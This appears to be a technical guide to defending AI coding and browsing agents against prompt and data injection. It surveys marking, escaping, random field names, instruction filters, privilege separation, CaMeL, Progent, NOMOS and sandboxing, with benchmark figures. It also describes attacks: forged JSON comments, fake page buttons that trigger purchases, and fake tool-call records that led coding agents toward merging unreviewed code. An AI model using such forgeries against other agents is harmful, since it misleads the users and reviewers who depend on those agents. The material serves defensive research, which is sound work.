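Full encoding preserves every character, so it also works for code, but some encodings are easier to abuse than others. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further on, and applying it twice restores the original. An attacker can therefore submit text that is already in ROT13, and the defence will turn it into a readable instruction. Base64 is much harder to abuse in this way because its output contains no spaces and almost no punctuation. However, it makes the text a third longer, and the model has to decode it without mistakes, since one wrong character in an error message is enough to make a code search fail.

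### How well marking works

Hines and colleagues tested Spotlighting on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the model abandoned its task. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 50 to 60% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries. A warning in the system message made almost no difference. Fixed marks halved the rate, marks between words lowered it to 3.1%, and Base64 encoding lowered it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time with marks between words and 1.8% with Base64.

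Marks between words did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding the text in Base64 lowered them badly, though GPT-4 could handle it on most of the tests. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended marks between words for most models, and encoding only for the most capable ones, once it has been tested on the intended task. They developed the method at Microsoft, which has since added it to its Prompt Shields filter in public preview.

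Later studies raised doubts about why marking works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a version that inserts a mark into emails every eight characters worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical attack phrases, and predicted that it would fail in some languages. In the public challenge described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), almost no attacks succeeded against Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, when Spotlighting was combined with a long input, but the model may not have understood the complicated formatting. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence for a defence unless the agent can still do its work.

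Two studies retested marking on newer models with AgentDojo's built-in version, which puts fixed delimiters around tool results. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) used the benchmark's strongest standard attack. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) used its own set of attacks, partly in Kurdish and Arabic.

| Model | Study | Attack success without marks | With fixed delimiters |
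|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Yu and colleagues | 26.5% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yu and colleagues | 22.2% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yu and colleagues | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | Rassul and Rashid | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rassul and Rashid | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Rassul and Rashid | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | Rassul and Rashid | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The increase on GPT-4o mini comes from 512 runs per condition and may be due to chance. Overall, fixed delimiters helped much less than in 2024, and on some models they didn't help at all. These results don't cover encoding or marks between words. Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports success rates above 95% against Spotlighting.

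For the code assistant, random delimiters are probably the best of the four. They add only a few tokens, leave the code unchanged and prevent exact forgeries of the delimiter, but they are not a reliable defence against a determined attacker.

### Why escaping binds a parser but not a model

A tool result often mixes text from a stranger with facts that the tool itself supplies. A comment on the bug report might arrive like this:

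```json
{"author": "eve", "role": "visitor",
 "body": "The log says \"invalid date\" twice."}
```

A JSON parser always treats an escaped quotation mark as part of the text, so nothing Eve writes can change the `author` field.

A language model has no fixed rule for escaped quotation marks. It receives the backslash and the quotation mark as tokens and predicts what comes next from patterns in its training data. In most of the JSON in that data, a quoted word such as `author` followed by a colon and a name was a field. The backslash indicates that this case is different, but the model may give it too little weight.

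Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe an attack in which the attacker writes a comment containing text that looks like a separate comment by someone else. If the developer has told the assistant to apply only fixes suggested by a maintainer, the forged comment can appear to come from a maintainer. The assistant still follows the developer's instruction, but it is wrong about who suggested the fix.

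Choi and colleagues express the difference from ordinary prompt injection in two formulas. Here I stands for the instructions, T for trusted data such as the author's name, U for untrusted data such as the comment's text, and A for what the attacker adds:

```
Instruction injection:  LLM(I, (T, U + A))  ≈  LLM(I + A, (T, U))
Data injection:         LLM(I, (T, U + A))  ≈  LLM(I, (T + A, U))
```

The left side is the same in both lines because the attacker can only add to the untrusted text. In the first line, the model responds almost as if the addition were part of its instructions. In the second, it responds as if the tool had supplied the addition as fact. Training a model to ignore instructions in data doesn't address the second case, because the forged comment doesn't have to contain any instructions.

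They measured this on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 157 test cases covering calendars, cloud files, emails, GitHub issues and comments, paper reviews and web pages. In each task, the model had to find a fact, such as who wrote the first comment, or work out a result from the whole response, such as the number of events. An attack succeeded if the model returned the attacker's data.

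On JSON, the attack succeeded in 31.3% of cases on Gemini 3 Pro and 43.3% on Gemini 3 Flash, with the other four models in between, even though all the quotation marks in the attacker's text were correctly escaped. Changing the character used as a quotation mark made little difference. On GPT-5.2, the attack succeeded in 41.8% of cases with escaped quotation marks, 43.3% with curly ones and 38.8% with dollar signs, which no JSON parser would accept as quotation marks. The structure of the forged text mattered more, with success falling to between 11.8% and 20.0% when it contained loose fields instead of a complete object.

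Escaping does not protect the model that reads the comment, but it is still necessary because without it the attacker could also mislead the parser.

### Random field names and deleted punctuation

Choi and colleagues tested two defences against these forgeries. One adds a random suffix to every field name and tells the model to trust only fields that have it. A builder could add the suffix like this:

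```python
def label(value, suffix):
    if isinstance(value, dict):
        return {name + "_" + suffix: label(item, suffix)
                for name, item in value.items()}
    if isinstance(value, list):
        return [label(item, suffix) for item in value]
    return value

labelled = label(issue, secrets.token_hex(3))
```

The comment's author then appears under a field name such as `author_4be19c`. This code labels every field name in the object, so it is safe only if the tool defines them all. If the bug tracker lets reporters add their own fields, the code must skip those, or it will label them as trusted.

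The other defence deletes quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields. The ranges below cover all six models, and utility is the share of questions that a model answered correctly without an attack:

| Defence | Attack success, JSON | Utility, JSON | Attack success, web pages | Utility, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3–43.3% | 81.2–84.8% | 33.3–100% | 97.8–100% |
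| Random names, attacker doesn't guess | 0–3.0% | 74.1–83.9% | 0% | 97.8–100% |
| Random names, attacker guesses correctly | 0–3.0% | As above | 60.0–100% | As above |
| Deleting delimiter-like characters | 0–3.0% | 67.9–72.3% | 0–26.7% | 67.2–80.6% |

On JSON, both defences stopped nearly all attacks, but deletion made every model less useful. It removed characters that appear in the forgeries but also in the web addresses and file paths needed to answer the questions, and it would reduce a code assistant's usefulness even more.

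Random suffixes lowered utility on two of the six models, from 81.2% to 74.1% on Claude Opus 4.5 and from 83.9% to 78.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the other four, utility changed by less than one point. The method also needs a format with named fields or identifiers, so it can't protect a Markdown document.

The results for web pages differ because the attacker wants the model to return a particular identifier. A browsing agent gives the model a simplified list of the buttons and text on a page, each with an identifier. The model replies with the identifier of the button to click, and the agent clicks the real button with that identifier. An attacker can write a product review that looks like a "Read more" button but has the identifier of the "Buy now" button. If the model chooses the fake button, the agent buys the product, but only if the attacker used the right identifier.

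Many agents number the elements in order, which makes the right identifier easy to predict. Choi and colleagues found that three browsing agents did this, including Claude in Chrome. Their attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which uses random identifiers. A builder should generate new random identifiers every time the agent reads a page and make them too long to guess.

It is less clear why a correct guess didn't help the attacker on JSON. The JSON version came with an instruction about which fields to trust, which may have made the models less likely to act on forged objects in general. Builders shouldn't rely on this effect. In a separate test with a complete agent, random suffixes stopped fewer attacks.

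Where the trusted field decides what the agent may use, ordinary code can apply the rule before the model reads anything:

```python
fixes = [comment["body"] for comment in issue["comments"]
         if comment["role"] == "maintainer"]
```

Here the parser determines who wrote each comment. Eve's forgery is only text inside her own `body` field, so the filter removes it with the rest of her comment. The filter also removes useful comments from visitors, and a maintainer's reply may still quote a stranger's text. But this filter doesn't depend on how a model interprets punctuation.

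### Removing instructions from tool results

A different kind of cleaning looks for instructions instead of delimiters. The simplest tools are detectors, which classify a whole tool result as safe or suspicious and block the suspicious ones. *PromptArmor* (2025) defines their false positive rate as the share of clean tool results that the detector wrongly flags. Even a low rate adds up, because an agent may read many results for one task. If the rate is f and the agent reads n results, the chance of at least one false alarm is

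1 − (1 − f)ⁿ,

assuming that the errors are independent. With a rate of 1% and 20 results, this is about 18%.

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) removes only the parts of a tool result that instruct an AI system. A small model predicts whether each token belongs to such an instruction, and the software deletes the tokens it flags. The filter should keep "To reproduce, delete the cache" because it addresses a person, but remove a sentence that tells an AI assistant to delete the cache, so it doesn't have to judge whether the writer meant harm.

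To create the sanitiser's training data, GPT-4 marked embedded instructions in 4,000 samples from existing datasets. A second version was also trained on 5,431 synthetic tool results containing injections. Both versions use a model with 279 million parameters that can label text but can't follow instructions, so an attacker can't give it commands but can still cause it to miss an injected instruction.

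On AgentDojo, the second version lowered attack success from 34.7% to 3.5% on GPT-4o, from 5.0% to 0.7% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 16.0% to 0.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without an attack, GPT-4o completed more tasks than before, while the other two models' completion rates fell by four to five percentage points. The benchmark has only 97 user tasks, so changes of this size may be due to chance.

Das and colleagues also tested how precisely the filter removes injected instructions. They inserted an instruction into a clean text, ran the filter and compared the result with the original. The two were identical in 82% of cases. In the others, the filter had left part of the instruction in place or removed legitimate text. Losing a single word from an error message can matter in a code search.

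The results on code are the least encouraging for the running example. In a benchmark with injected instructions in different kinds of text, the first version lowered attack success from 68.5% to 5.5% for questions about emails, but only from 35.5% to 35.0% for questions about code. The second version lowered the rate for code to 33.0%. The filter had removed the instructions correctly but left the malicious code that came with them. A harmful patch suggested in a comment could therefore pass through intact.

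Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack an email assistant protected by the first version of the filter. The experts knew how the filter worked but didn't have the trained model. Only two strategies succeeded. One put punctuation inside words, which the second version learned to handle. The other presented the instruction as a third party's compliance rule, and it worked in one of 360 attempts. Das and colleagues accept this as a limit of any filter that looks for explicit instructions.

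A similar problem may cause false positives in legal and financial documents, which are full of phrases such as "the tenant shall". *PARSE* (2026) suggests that a filter like CommandSans might delete these phrases, but presents this as an untested hypothesis. A builder can easily check this by running the filter over a few hundred of their own documents and reading what it removes.

### Passing on only the needed fields

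Instead of searching for bad text, the host can pass on only what the task needs. If the assistant has to email someone, it needs the address from the contact list but not the notes field, where an attacker could write a paragraph. Yu and colleagues have a language model do this selection:

1. When the agent calls a tool, the model states what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. A date, for example, might have to be in the form YYYY-MM-DD.
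2. When the result arrives, the model extracts only the data that fits this description.
3. A further check presents text to the model and observes whether it responds with a tool call. If it does, the model removes the part that caused the call.

The last step exists for long texts such as emails, where the needed field may itself contain an injection. Both parts together lowered attack success to between 0.0% and 0.5% on the three models that Yu and colleagues tested, but the agents also completed far fewer tasks. The following results show how much the main cleaning methods cost. All come from AgentDojo, but the models and attacks differ, so each row should be read separately:

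| Method | Model | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed without an attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing instructions (CommandSans, second version) | GPT-4o | 34.7% → 3.5% | 69.1% → 77.3% |
| Blocking suspicious results (detector tested by Das and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 34.7% → 0.0% | 69.1% → 7.2% |
| Blocking suspicious results (PIGuard) | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Under 10% → 0.0% | 89.5% → 54.4% |
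| Extracting needed data, with the further check | gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% → 0.5% | 61.9% → 48.5% |
| Extracting needed data, with the further check | Qwen3-32B | 29.8% → 0.1% | 83.5% → 45.4% |

*AutoDojo* (2026) reports results for PIGuard, a detector. Most of these attacks failed against DeepSeek-v4-Pro even without PIGuard, so the detector could stop few more. It also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by more than a third.

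Much of the loss in the last row comes from the further check. Qwen3-32B completed 63.9% of tasks with extraction alone and 42.3% with the check alone. Yu and colleagues found that the model often mistook normal data for the cause of a tool call and deleted it. This is likely to happen with bug reports, since a good one gives the assistant reason to call a search tool.

Extraction works best when the expected value has a narrow format, because ordinary code can then check the result, as with the schema for `context`. For example, a check for a date would reject a sentence. Extraction is much weaker for an error message, which can be any text.

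It also can't verify that a correctly formatted value is true. Yu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to pay a doctor, where a planted note gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address has the right format, and the agent calls only the tools it was supposed to call. Their benchmark mostly tests for unauthorised tool calls, so its low attack success rates are weak evidence of protection against false values.

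### Whether prompt injection can have a parameterised query

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous. A database can receive a value separately from the query, but a language model predicts the next token from all the text so far and has no separate place for data. Marking the text or training the model can only add a distinction between data and instructions on top of next-token prediction. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

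David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Developers can usually repair such a program, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk in a language model. He considers marking worthwhile because it makes attacks harder. He is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

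Hines and colleagues had reached a similar view of their own method. They compared it with early telephone networks, which sent control tones and voices over the same line, so callers could imitate the tones and make free calls. Telephone companies solved this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues wanted the same for language models but saw no straightforward way to build it with current designs.

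Researchers who train models to separate instructions from data reply, in effect, that a model can learn a distinction it doesn't start with. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign teach it through examples, while ASIDE gives instructions and data different internal representations, which comes closer to a second channel. Choi and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this position. They found that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI trained to resist injected instructions, followed them in only 0.2% of 935 attacks without any added defence.

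This result supports the trainers' claim that the risk can become small, but it doesn't refute David C's claim that some risk will remain. At 0.2%, about two of the 935 attacks still worked, and an attacker who finds one of them can use it again. *The Attacker Moves Second* also reports that attackers who adapted to Meta-SecAlign raised their success rate from 2% to 96%. The model that resisted nearly all the injected instructions also accepted forged JSON data in 41.8% of cases. Choi and colleagues suggest training models to distinguish trusted from untrusted data as well. A parameterised query needs no such training because the database doesn't have to detect attacks.

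David C therefore advises developers to limit what the system can do with ordinary code, and not to use a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an assistant that has read a stranger's bug report could do only what the stranger is allowed to do.

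## Separating privileges so that an injection can do little

Privilege separation restricts only the part of a system that is exposed to untrusted text. That part lacks the authority to do harm, while a small, separate part keeps that authority and uses it only for a few specific requests. If the whole assistant instead dropped to a stranger's privileges whenever it read a bug report, it could not edit the code or open the developer's private files.

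### The monitor in OpenSSH

OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, needs high privileges on the server. It has to use the machine's private key, check passwords and start a session for the user who logs in. In older versions, the process with these privileges also parsed everything that strangers sent over the network, so a bug in the parsing code could give an attacker the whole machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided the work between two processes:

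- A child process handles all network traffic. Before it reads anything, it switches to an otherwise unused user ID and makes an empty folder the root of its file system, so it can't open any of the machine's files.
- A monitor keeps the privileges and waits for requests from the child. Each request starts with its length and a number for its type.

The child can request a signature made with the private key, but not the key itself, and it can have the monitor check a password without being able to read the password database. The monitor also tracks the stage of the login. At first it accepts only two types of request, both for setting up encryption. It then accepts only a request to look up the user name, and only after that a request to check a password. If the child sends a request out of turn, the monitor shuts down. After a successful login, the monitor starts a new process with only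 the user's rights.

The monitor checks the important facts itself. In a challenge-response login, for example, it stores the challenge it issued and checks the response against that challenge, so even an attacker who fully controls the child can't make the monitor accept a failed login.

About two thirds of OpenSSH's code, including outside libraries, now runs without special privileges. Provos and colleagues changed only 2% of the existing code and added about 3,000 lines, and logins did not take noticeably longer. They list five serious bugs whose damage the design limits, including some that nobody knew about when they wrote it. According to an OpenSSH README file, privilege separation is now mandatory.

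### Reading, deciding and acting

In a simple agent, one model reads the bug report and decides what to do, and the process around it often holds every credential. The code assistant could divide these jobs as follows:

| Part | What it receives | What it may do | What it never gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader (a model) | The issue's text | Return values in a fixed format | Tools, files, credentials |
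| Planner (a model) | The developer's request, the tool descriptions | Propose tool calls | The issue's raw text, credentials |
| Monitor (ordinary code) | Proposed tool calls | Check them and start a worker | Free-form commands |
| Search worker | A pattern and a folder | Read the source files | Network access, credentials |
| Editing worker | A patch | Change a copy of the project | Network access, credentials |
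| Publishing worker | A finished comment | Post it to this issue | Source files, other tokens |

The workers are typed handlers that run in separate processes. Only the publishing worker holds the bug tracker's token, so even if a search pattern ran a command, that command couldn't use the token. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a software framework with a similar division, in which the model proposes actions and the host application authorises and records them. The paper claims no formal safety guarantee.

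An agent's monitor has a harder task than OpenSSH's, which can check whether a password is correct. No such test can determine whether a search pattern serves the developer's purpose. The agent's monitor can enforce which calls are allowed, in what order and with what range of values, but these rules are not enough to judge a value that came from untrusted text.

The monitor should also keep its own record of which tools have run. Choi and colleagues put a fake tool call and a harmless fake result into the description of a proposed code change. Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, treated the change as already reviewed and moved to merge it. All three asked the user for approval first, but this didn't help because the explanation on the screen was based on the same false record. A monitor that blocks the merge until it has fetched the changed code itself would at least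 give the model the real code.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed separating the reader from the planner. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, the controller, passes values between them. If the developer asks for a summary of issue 214, the steps are:

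1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the issue and store it as `$ISSUE`.
2. The controller does so and reports only that `$ISSUE` now exists.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$ISSUE`.
4. The controller gives the issue's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$SUMMARY`.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$SUMMARY` to the developer.

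The privileged model sees only the names of the variables, so a planted instruction in the issue never reaches it. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of answers, such as "bug" or "question", because the controller can check that the answer is in the set before passing it on. An attacker can still cause a wrong choice, but can't get their own text to the privileged model.

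Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and it fails if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. The summary could also persuade the developer to paste private data into a website. If the interface displays links or images, their addresses can carry private data to an attacker's server, so he would allow only addresses on an approved list.

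A related design uses a fixed plan, in which the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted and the software permits only those calls. If the plan is two searches, an attacker can't add an email. However, many plans contain values that the agent learns only later, such as the name of a function to search for, and an attacker may supply those. Fixed plans also work badly for debugging, because each search result affects where a programmer looks next. Kim and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which an agent that chooses its own steps adapts better but gives attackers more opportunities to redirect it.

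### One task through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the two models with a planned program and keeps track of where each value came from. Suppose the developer asks the assistant to email the debug log to the person whom issue 214 names as the owner of the date parser. A program like the example in Willison (2025), *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, would be:

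```python
issue = get_issue(214)
owner = query_quarantined_llm(
    f"Find the email address of the parser's owner in: {issue}",
    output_schema=EmailStr)
log = read_file("logs/debug.log")
send_email(recipient=owner, subject="Debug log", body=log)
```

CaMeL handles the task in this order:

1. The planning model writes the program in a restricted form of Python. Nothing has fetched the issue yet, so its text can't influence the program.
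2. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, fetches the issue and attaches a label to it. The label records the value's sources and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the issue and must return an email address. Suppose a stranger has added a comment that gives their own address as the owner's, and the model returns that one.
4. The interpreter gives `owner` a label that includes the sources of everything used to produce it.
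5. It reads the log and labels that too.
6. Before it sends the email, it runs the policy for `send_email`.

At this point, the labels are:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `issue` | Bug tracker, where strangers can write | Anyone |
| `owner` | Quarantined model, bug tracker | Anyone |
| `log` | Developer's disk | The project team |
| `"Debug log"` | The plan | Anyone |

CaMeL's policies are Python functions that inspect a call, its arguments and their labels, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. A simplified policy for this tool could look like this:

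```python
def may_send_email(recipient, body):
    if recipient.sources <= {"developer", "plan"}:
        return "allow"
    if recipient.value in body.readers:
        return "allow"
    return "ask the developer"
```

The stranger's address fails both tests because it comes from the bug tracker and its owner is not on the project team. If the issue names a real team member, the address passes the second test and the email goes out without a question. A full policy would also check the subject line, which could contain private data.

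Labels have to follow decisions as well as values. In the next program, no text from the issue reaches the second tool, but the issue's author can still determine whether that tool runs:

```python
if query_quarantined_llm(f"Is this urgent? {issue}", output_schema=bool):
    restart_server()
```

CaMeL's strict mode tracks these implicit flows, so a policy can block the restart because the condition depended on untrusted text. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models agents mathematically, such tracking should ensure that changing untrusted data does not change any value that counts as trusted. The paper includes a version of CaMeL's email example in which the recipient's address remains untrusted up to the policy check.

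CaMeL normally discovers a forbidden call only when the program reaches it, possibly after many expensive steps. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole program before any tool runs. Their software converts it into a diagram of possible states and tests rules such as

AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted).

AG means "in every state on every path", so the rule requires a trusted recipient whenever the program sends a direct message. If the check fails, the software reports a path that breaks the rule, and the planning model can repair the program. The check can reject safe programs, partly because it simplifies loops. It also can't use values that aren't known yet, so CaMeL must still check its policies when the tools run.

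### Policies on tool calls

Many agents can't write a complete program in advance. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the model read everything and choose its next step freely, but check each tool call against a policy. For the original task of investigating issue 214, the policy could be:

```
allow get_issue     if number = 214
allow search_code   if folder = "src"
block everything else
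```

The check is ordinary code, so it gives the same answer every time, whatever the model has read. Writing a policy by hand for each task would be impractical, so a language model drafts it from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. This model may read an attacker's text and propose a rule that allows emails.

Progent guards against this by comparing the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the update takes effect automatically only when

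A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver, a program that decides such logical questions exactly, makes the comparison. Any update that permits a new call needs approval, so the assistant has to ask if it finds that it should also search the `tests` folder. The solver can't distinguish this harmless request from an attacker's, so the protection depends on who approves the updates. Progent can send them to a person, reject them all or accept them all, though accepting them all removes this protection. In AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval.

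Shi and colleagues report that Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench.

A policy based on the user's request can be too vague. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller open-weight model. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Most of the successful attacks involved requests to pay a bill. These requests didn't name the recipient's account, so Progent's policy had no account number to enforce.

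Their own system, NOMOS, takes its rules from the organisation's written policy instead. A language model converts the document into rules once, before the agent starts work. One rule allows payments only to recipients that the user has named or paid before. It stopped every payment to the attacker's account, and the agent completed 70.8% of the tasks when there was no attack. The rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill. The comparison covers 16 tasks, too few to establish that NOMOS preserves more utility than Progent.

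These rules also catch mistakes when nobody is attacking. In a simulation of airline customer service, 66.3% of the calls that changed a booking or other data violated the written policy, compared with 2.6% when NOMOS was used.

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks the user to confirm a set of rules for commands, file paths and network addresses before the first tool call. It asks again about anything the rules don't clearly allow or forbid. It stopped every attack in AgentDojo, though the models tested already resisted at least 92.78% of those attacks without it. The harder test used skills, which are files of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. An injected instruction looks legitimate in a skill file because the file is meant to give instructions. In this test, ClawGuard raised the share of attacks stopped from 56.67% to 86.67%.

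*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model as the monitor. This model receives the user's request, the proposed call and a short history, but not the untrusted text. The attack success rate fell to 0.65%, and utility fell by an average of 1.45%. The attacks were handwritten and did not target the second model. The monitor's decisions are still a model's judgements, so they lack the firm guarantee that Progent's comparison provides.

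The simplest version of these ideas may be enough for some agents. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results from AgentDojo's published GPT-4o runs. In one defence, a model picks the tools for the task before the agent reads anything, and the agent can use only those tools. With this filter, attacks succeeded in 6.5% of cases, compared with 40.2% with Spotlighting, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without a defence. The filter would remove the email tool from an agent investigating a bug, but it can't stop an attacker from misusing a tool that the task needs.

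### Why isolating the model was not enough

Most of these tests use planted instructions. Choi and colleagues also tested complete agents against forged data, such as Eve's imitation of a maintainer's comment. They used 96 AgentDojo tasks with 108 attacks, and every agent ran on GPT-5.2:

| Defence | Attack success | How attacks still succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | The model accepted forged fields as the tool's own |
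| Filter that looks for instructions | 50.0% | The forgeries contained no instructions |
| Model that compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% | The actions still fitted the request |
| Fixed plan (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% | Forged values entered the planned calls |
| Random field names | 28.7% | The model included fake list entries in totals |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% | The quarantined model returned forged values |
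| CaMeL with policies | 23.1% | A bug removed some labels |
| Progent | 22.2% | The policy did not restrict the forged value |
| Strict CaMeL | 0% | None did |

CaMeL without policies is the two-model pattern. It protects the plan, but the forged-data attacks did not change the plan. In the email example, a forged comment can make the quarantined model extract the wrong address. The planning model never receives the forgery, so it can't detect it. Only the label shows that the address came from a stranger.

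The result for CaMeL with policies shows how fragile this protection can be. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, the software failed to copy the label to the new value, so the policies treated the stranger's data as trusted. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

Strict CaMeL stopped every attack, but when there was no attack the agent completed only 36.5% of tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent, 83.3% with random field names and 81.4% with Progent. *SPA* (2026) reports a similar loss of utility with a different system. Tracking data reduced attack success from an already low rate to zero in 949 runs, but utility fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The data-tracking check stopped about half of the runs, typically because the agent tried to pass untrusted tool output to a more sensitive tool.

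Part of this problem comes from labels that are too broad. If a quarantined model reads a comment together with its author's name, its answer must take the less trusted label, even if it returns only the name. Ordinary code can read `issue["author"]` directly and keep the name's more trusted label. Developers should therefore use the quarantined model only for text that code can't parse.

Strict tracking may also reduce utility less as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts this for CaMeL as models write better plans and programs. For now, strict tracking makes most sense for a few tools that send money, publish data or delete things. An assistant that only searches local files and shows the results to the developer gains much less from it.

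### Confining the processes

Policies control only the calls that the monitor sees. If a flaw in a worker lets an attacker run code, that code can bypass the monitor and request files or network connections directly from the operating system. A sandbox limits which of these requests the operating system allows.

On Linux, the search worker could start `grep` through bubblewrap, a small sandboxing program:

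```python
BOX = ["bwrap", "--unshare-all", "--die-with-parent", "--new-session",
       "--clearenv", "--ro-bind", "/usr", "/usr",
       "--symlink", "usr/lib", "/lib", "--symlink", "usr/lib64", "/lib64",
       "--ro-bind", str(PROJECT / "src"), "/src"]

subprocess.run(BOX + ["/usr/bin/grep", "-rF", "--", pattern, "/src"],
               capture_output=True)
```

This sandbox contains only the system's programs and the source folder, both read-only. A faulty search therefore can't return passwords from a settings file elsewhere on the disk.

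An editing worker needs to write files, so it should get a copy of the project. Its changes can still do harm after someone copies them back, because build scripts, editor settings and Git hooks (programs that Git runs automatically) may run on the developer's machine, outside the sandbox. The monitor should reject changes to such files or show them separately for review. The agent's configuration and policy files should stay outside the sandbox.

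Network access needs its own limit. Provos and colleagues note that OpenSSH's child process could still open network connections and exploit machines that trusted the server's address. In the search example, `--unshare-all` removes the connection to the outside. A worker that has to download packages can use a proxy that permits only certain sites, but if strangers can upload to one of those sites, the worker could still send private data there.

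Credentials often reach a worker by accident, since a new process normally inherits its parent's environment variables. The option `--clearenv` removes them. If a worker has to make authenticated requests, the monitor can add the token after the request leaves the sandbox, much as OpenSSH's monitor provides signatures but keeps the key. The token should also cover as little as possible, such as read access to one project, because a worker that never sees the token can still do harm through the requests that the monitor accepts.

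Each worker should run without administrator rights and, ideally, under its own user ID, so that it can't interfere with other workers. It also needs limits on memory, processor time and the number of processes it can start. It must not have access to the control socket of a container system such as Docker, because a program that can use this socket can usually take over the whole machine. Even with these limits, a flaw in the operating system's kernel could let an attacker escape. Provos and colleagues assumed that no such flaw exists, and running the worker in a separate virtual machine reduces the dependence on that assumption.

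A sandbox has no information about what the user wants. The operating system can stop the search worker from reading a private key, but it can't determine whether the developer asked to publish a comment, so the monitor's policy is still needed alongside the sandbox.

### Harm within the permitted actions

An attacker can still misuse whatever the policy allows. In the banking tests, NOMOS stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases the agent sent the money to someone the user had paid before, which the rule permitted. CaMeL's email policy has the same gap, since a forged comment could make the agent send the debug log to the wrong member of the project team.

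An injection can also do harm through the agent's answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent checks tool calls but not the text the agent writes. An injection in a bug report could therefore lead the assistant to blame the wrong function or suggest a fix with a security hole. The developer might then install the fix themselves, with full privileges.

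Policies can also be incomplete. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested enforcement against an attacker assumed to fully control the model, by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into 609 test runs. Eighteen attacks succeeded, four of them because the policy did not forbid a particular combination of actions. A rule that allows reading a private file and a rule that allows posting a comment may each look reasonable, but together they allow a leak.

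### What policies cost

A policy that is too strict stops legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a list of known payment recipients with two recent models. The list blocked a user's first payment to a new recipient, which lowered the share of completed tasks from 100% to 80%. No attack succeeded with or without the list, so in this small test it only made the agent less useful. It could still help against a stronger attack.

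Using a language model to write rules saves time but introduces errors. In the NOMOS experiments, one written policy required customers to log in before any other action. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until login, including the two tools needed to log in. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules for faults of this kind.

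Such checks compare a rule with the tools' definitions, so they miss rules that are technically valid but unreasonable. Yu, Kim and Choi found such rules by applying them to recordings of the agent running without a defence. One rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls to a tool in runs where the agent had completed its task. Any builder with logs can run this test before turning a policy on, and should repeat it whenever a tool gains an argument or the organisation changes its rules.

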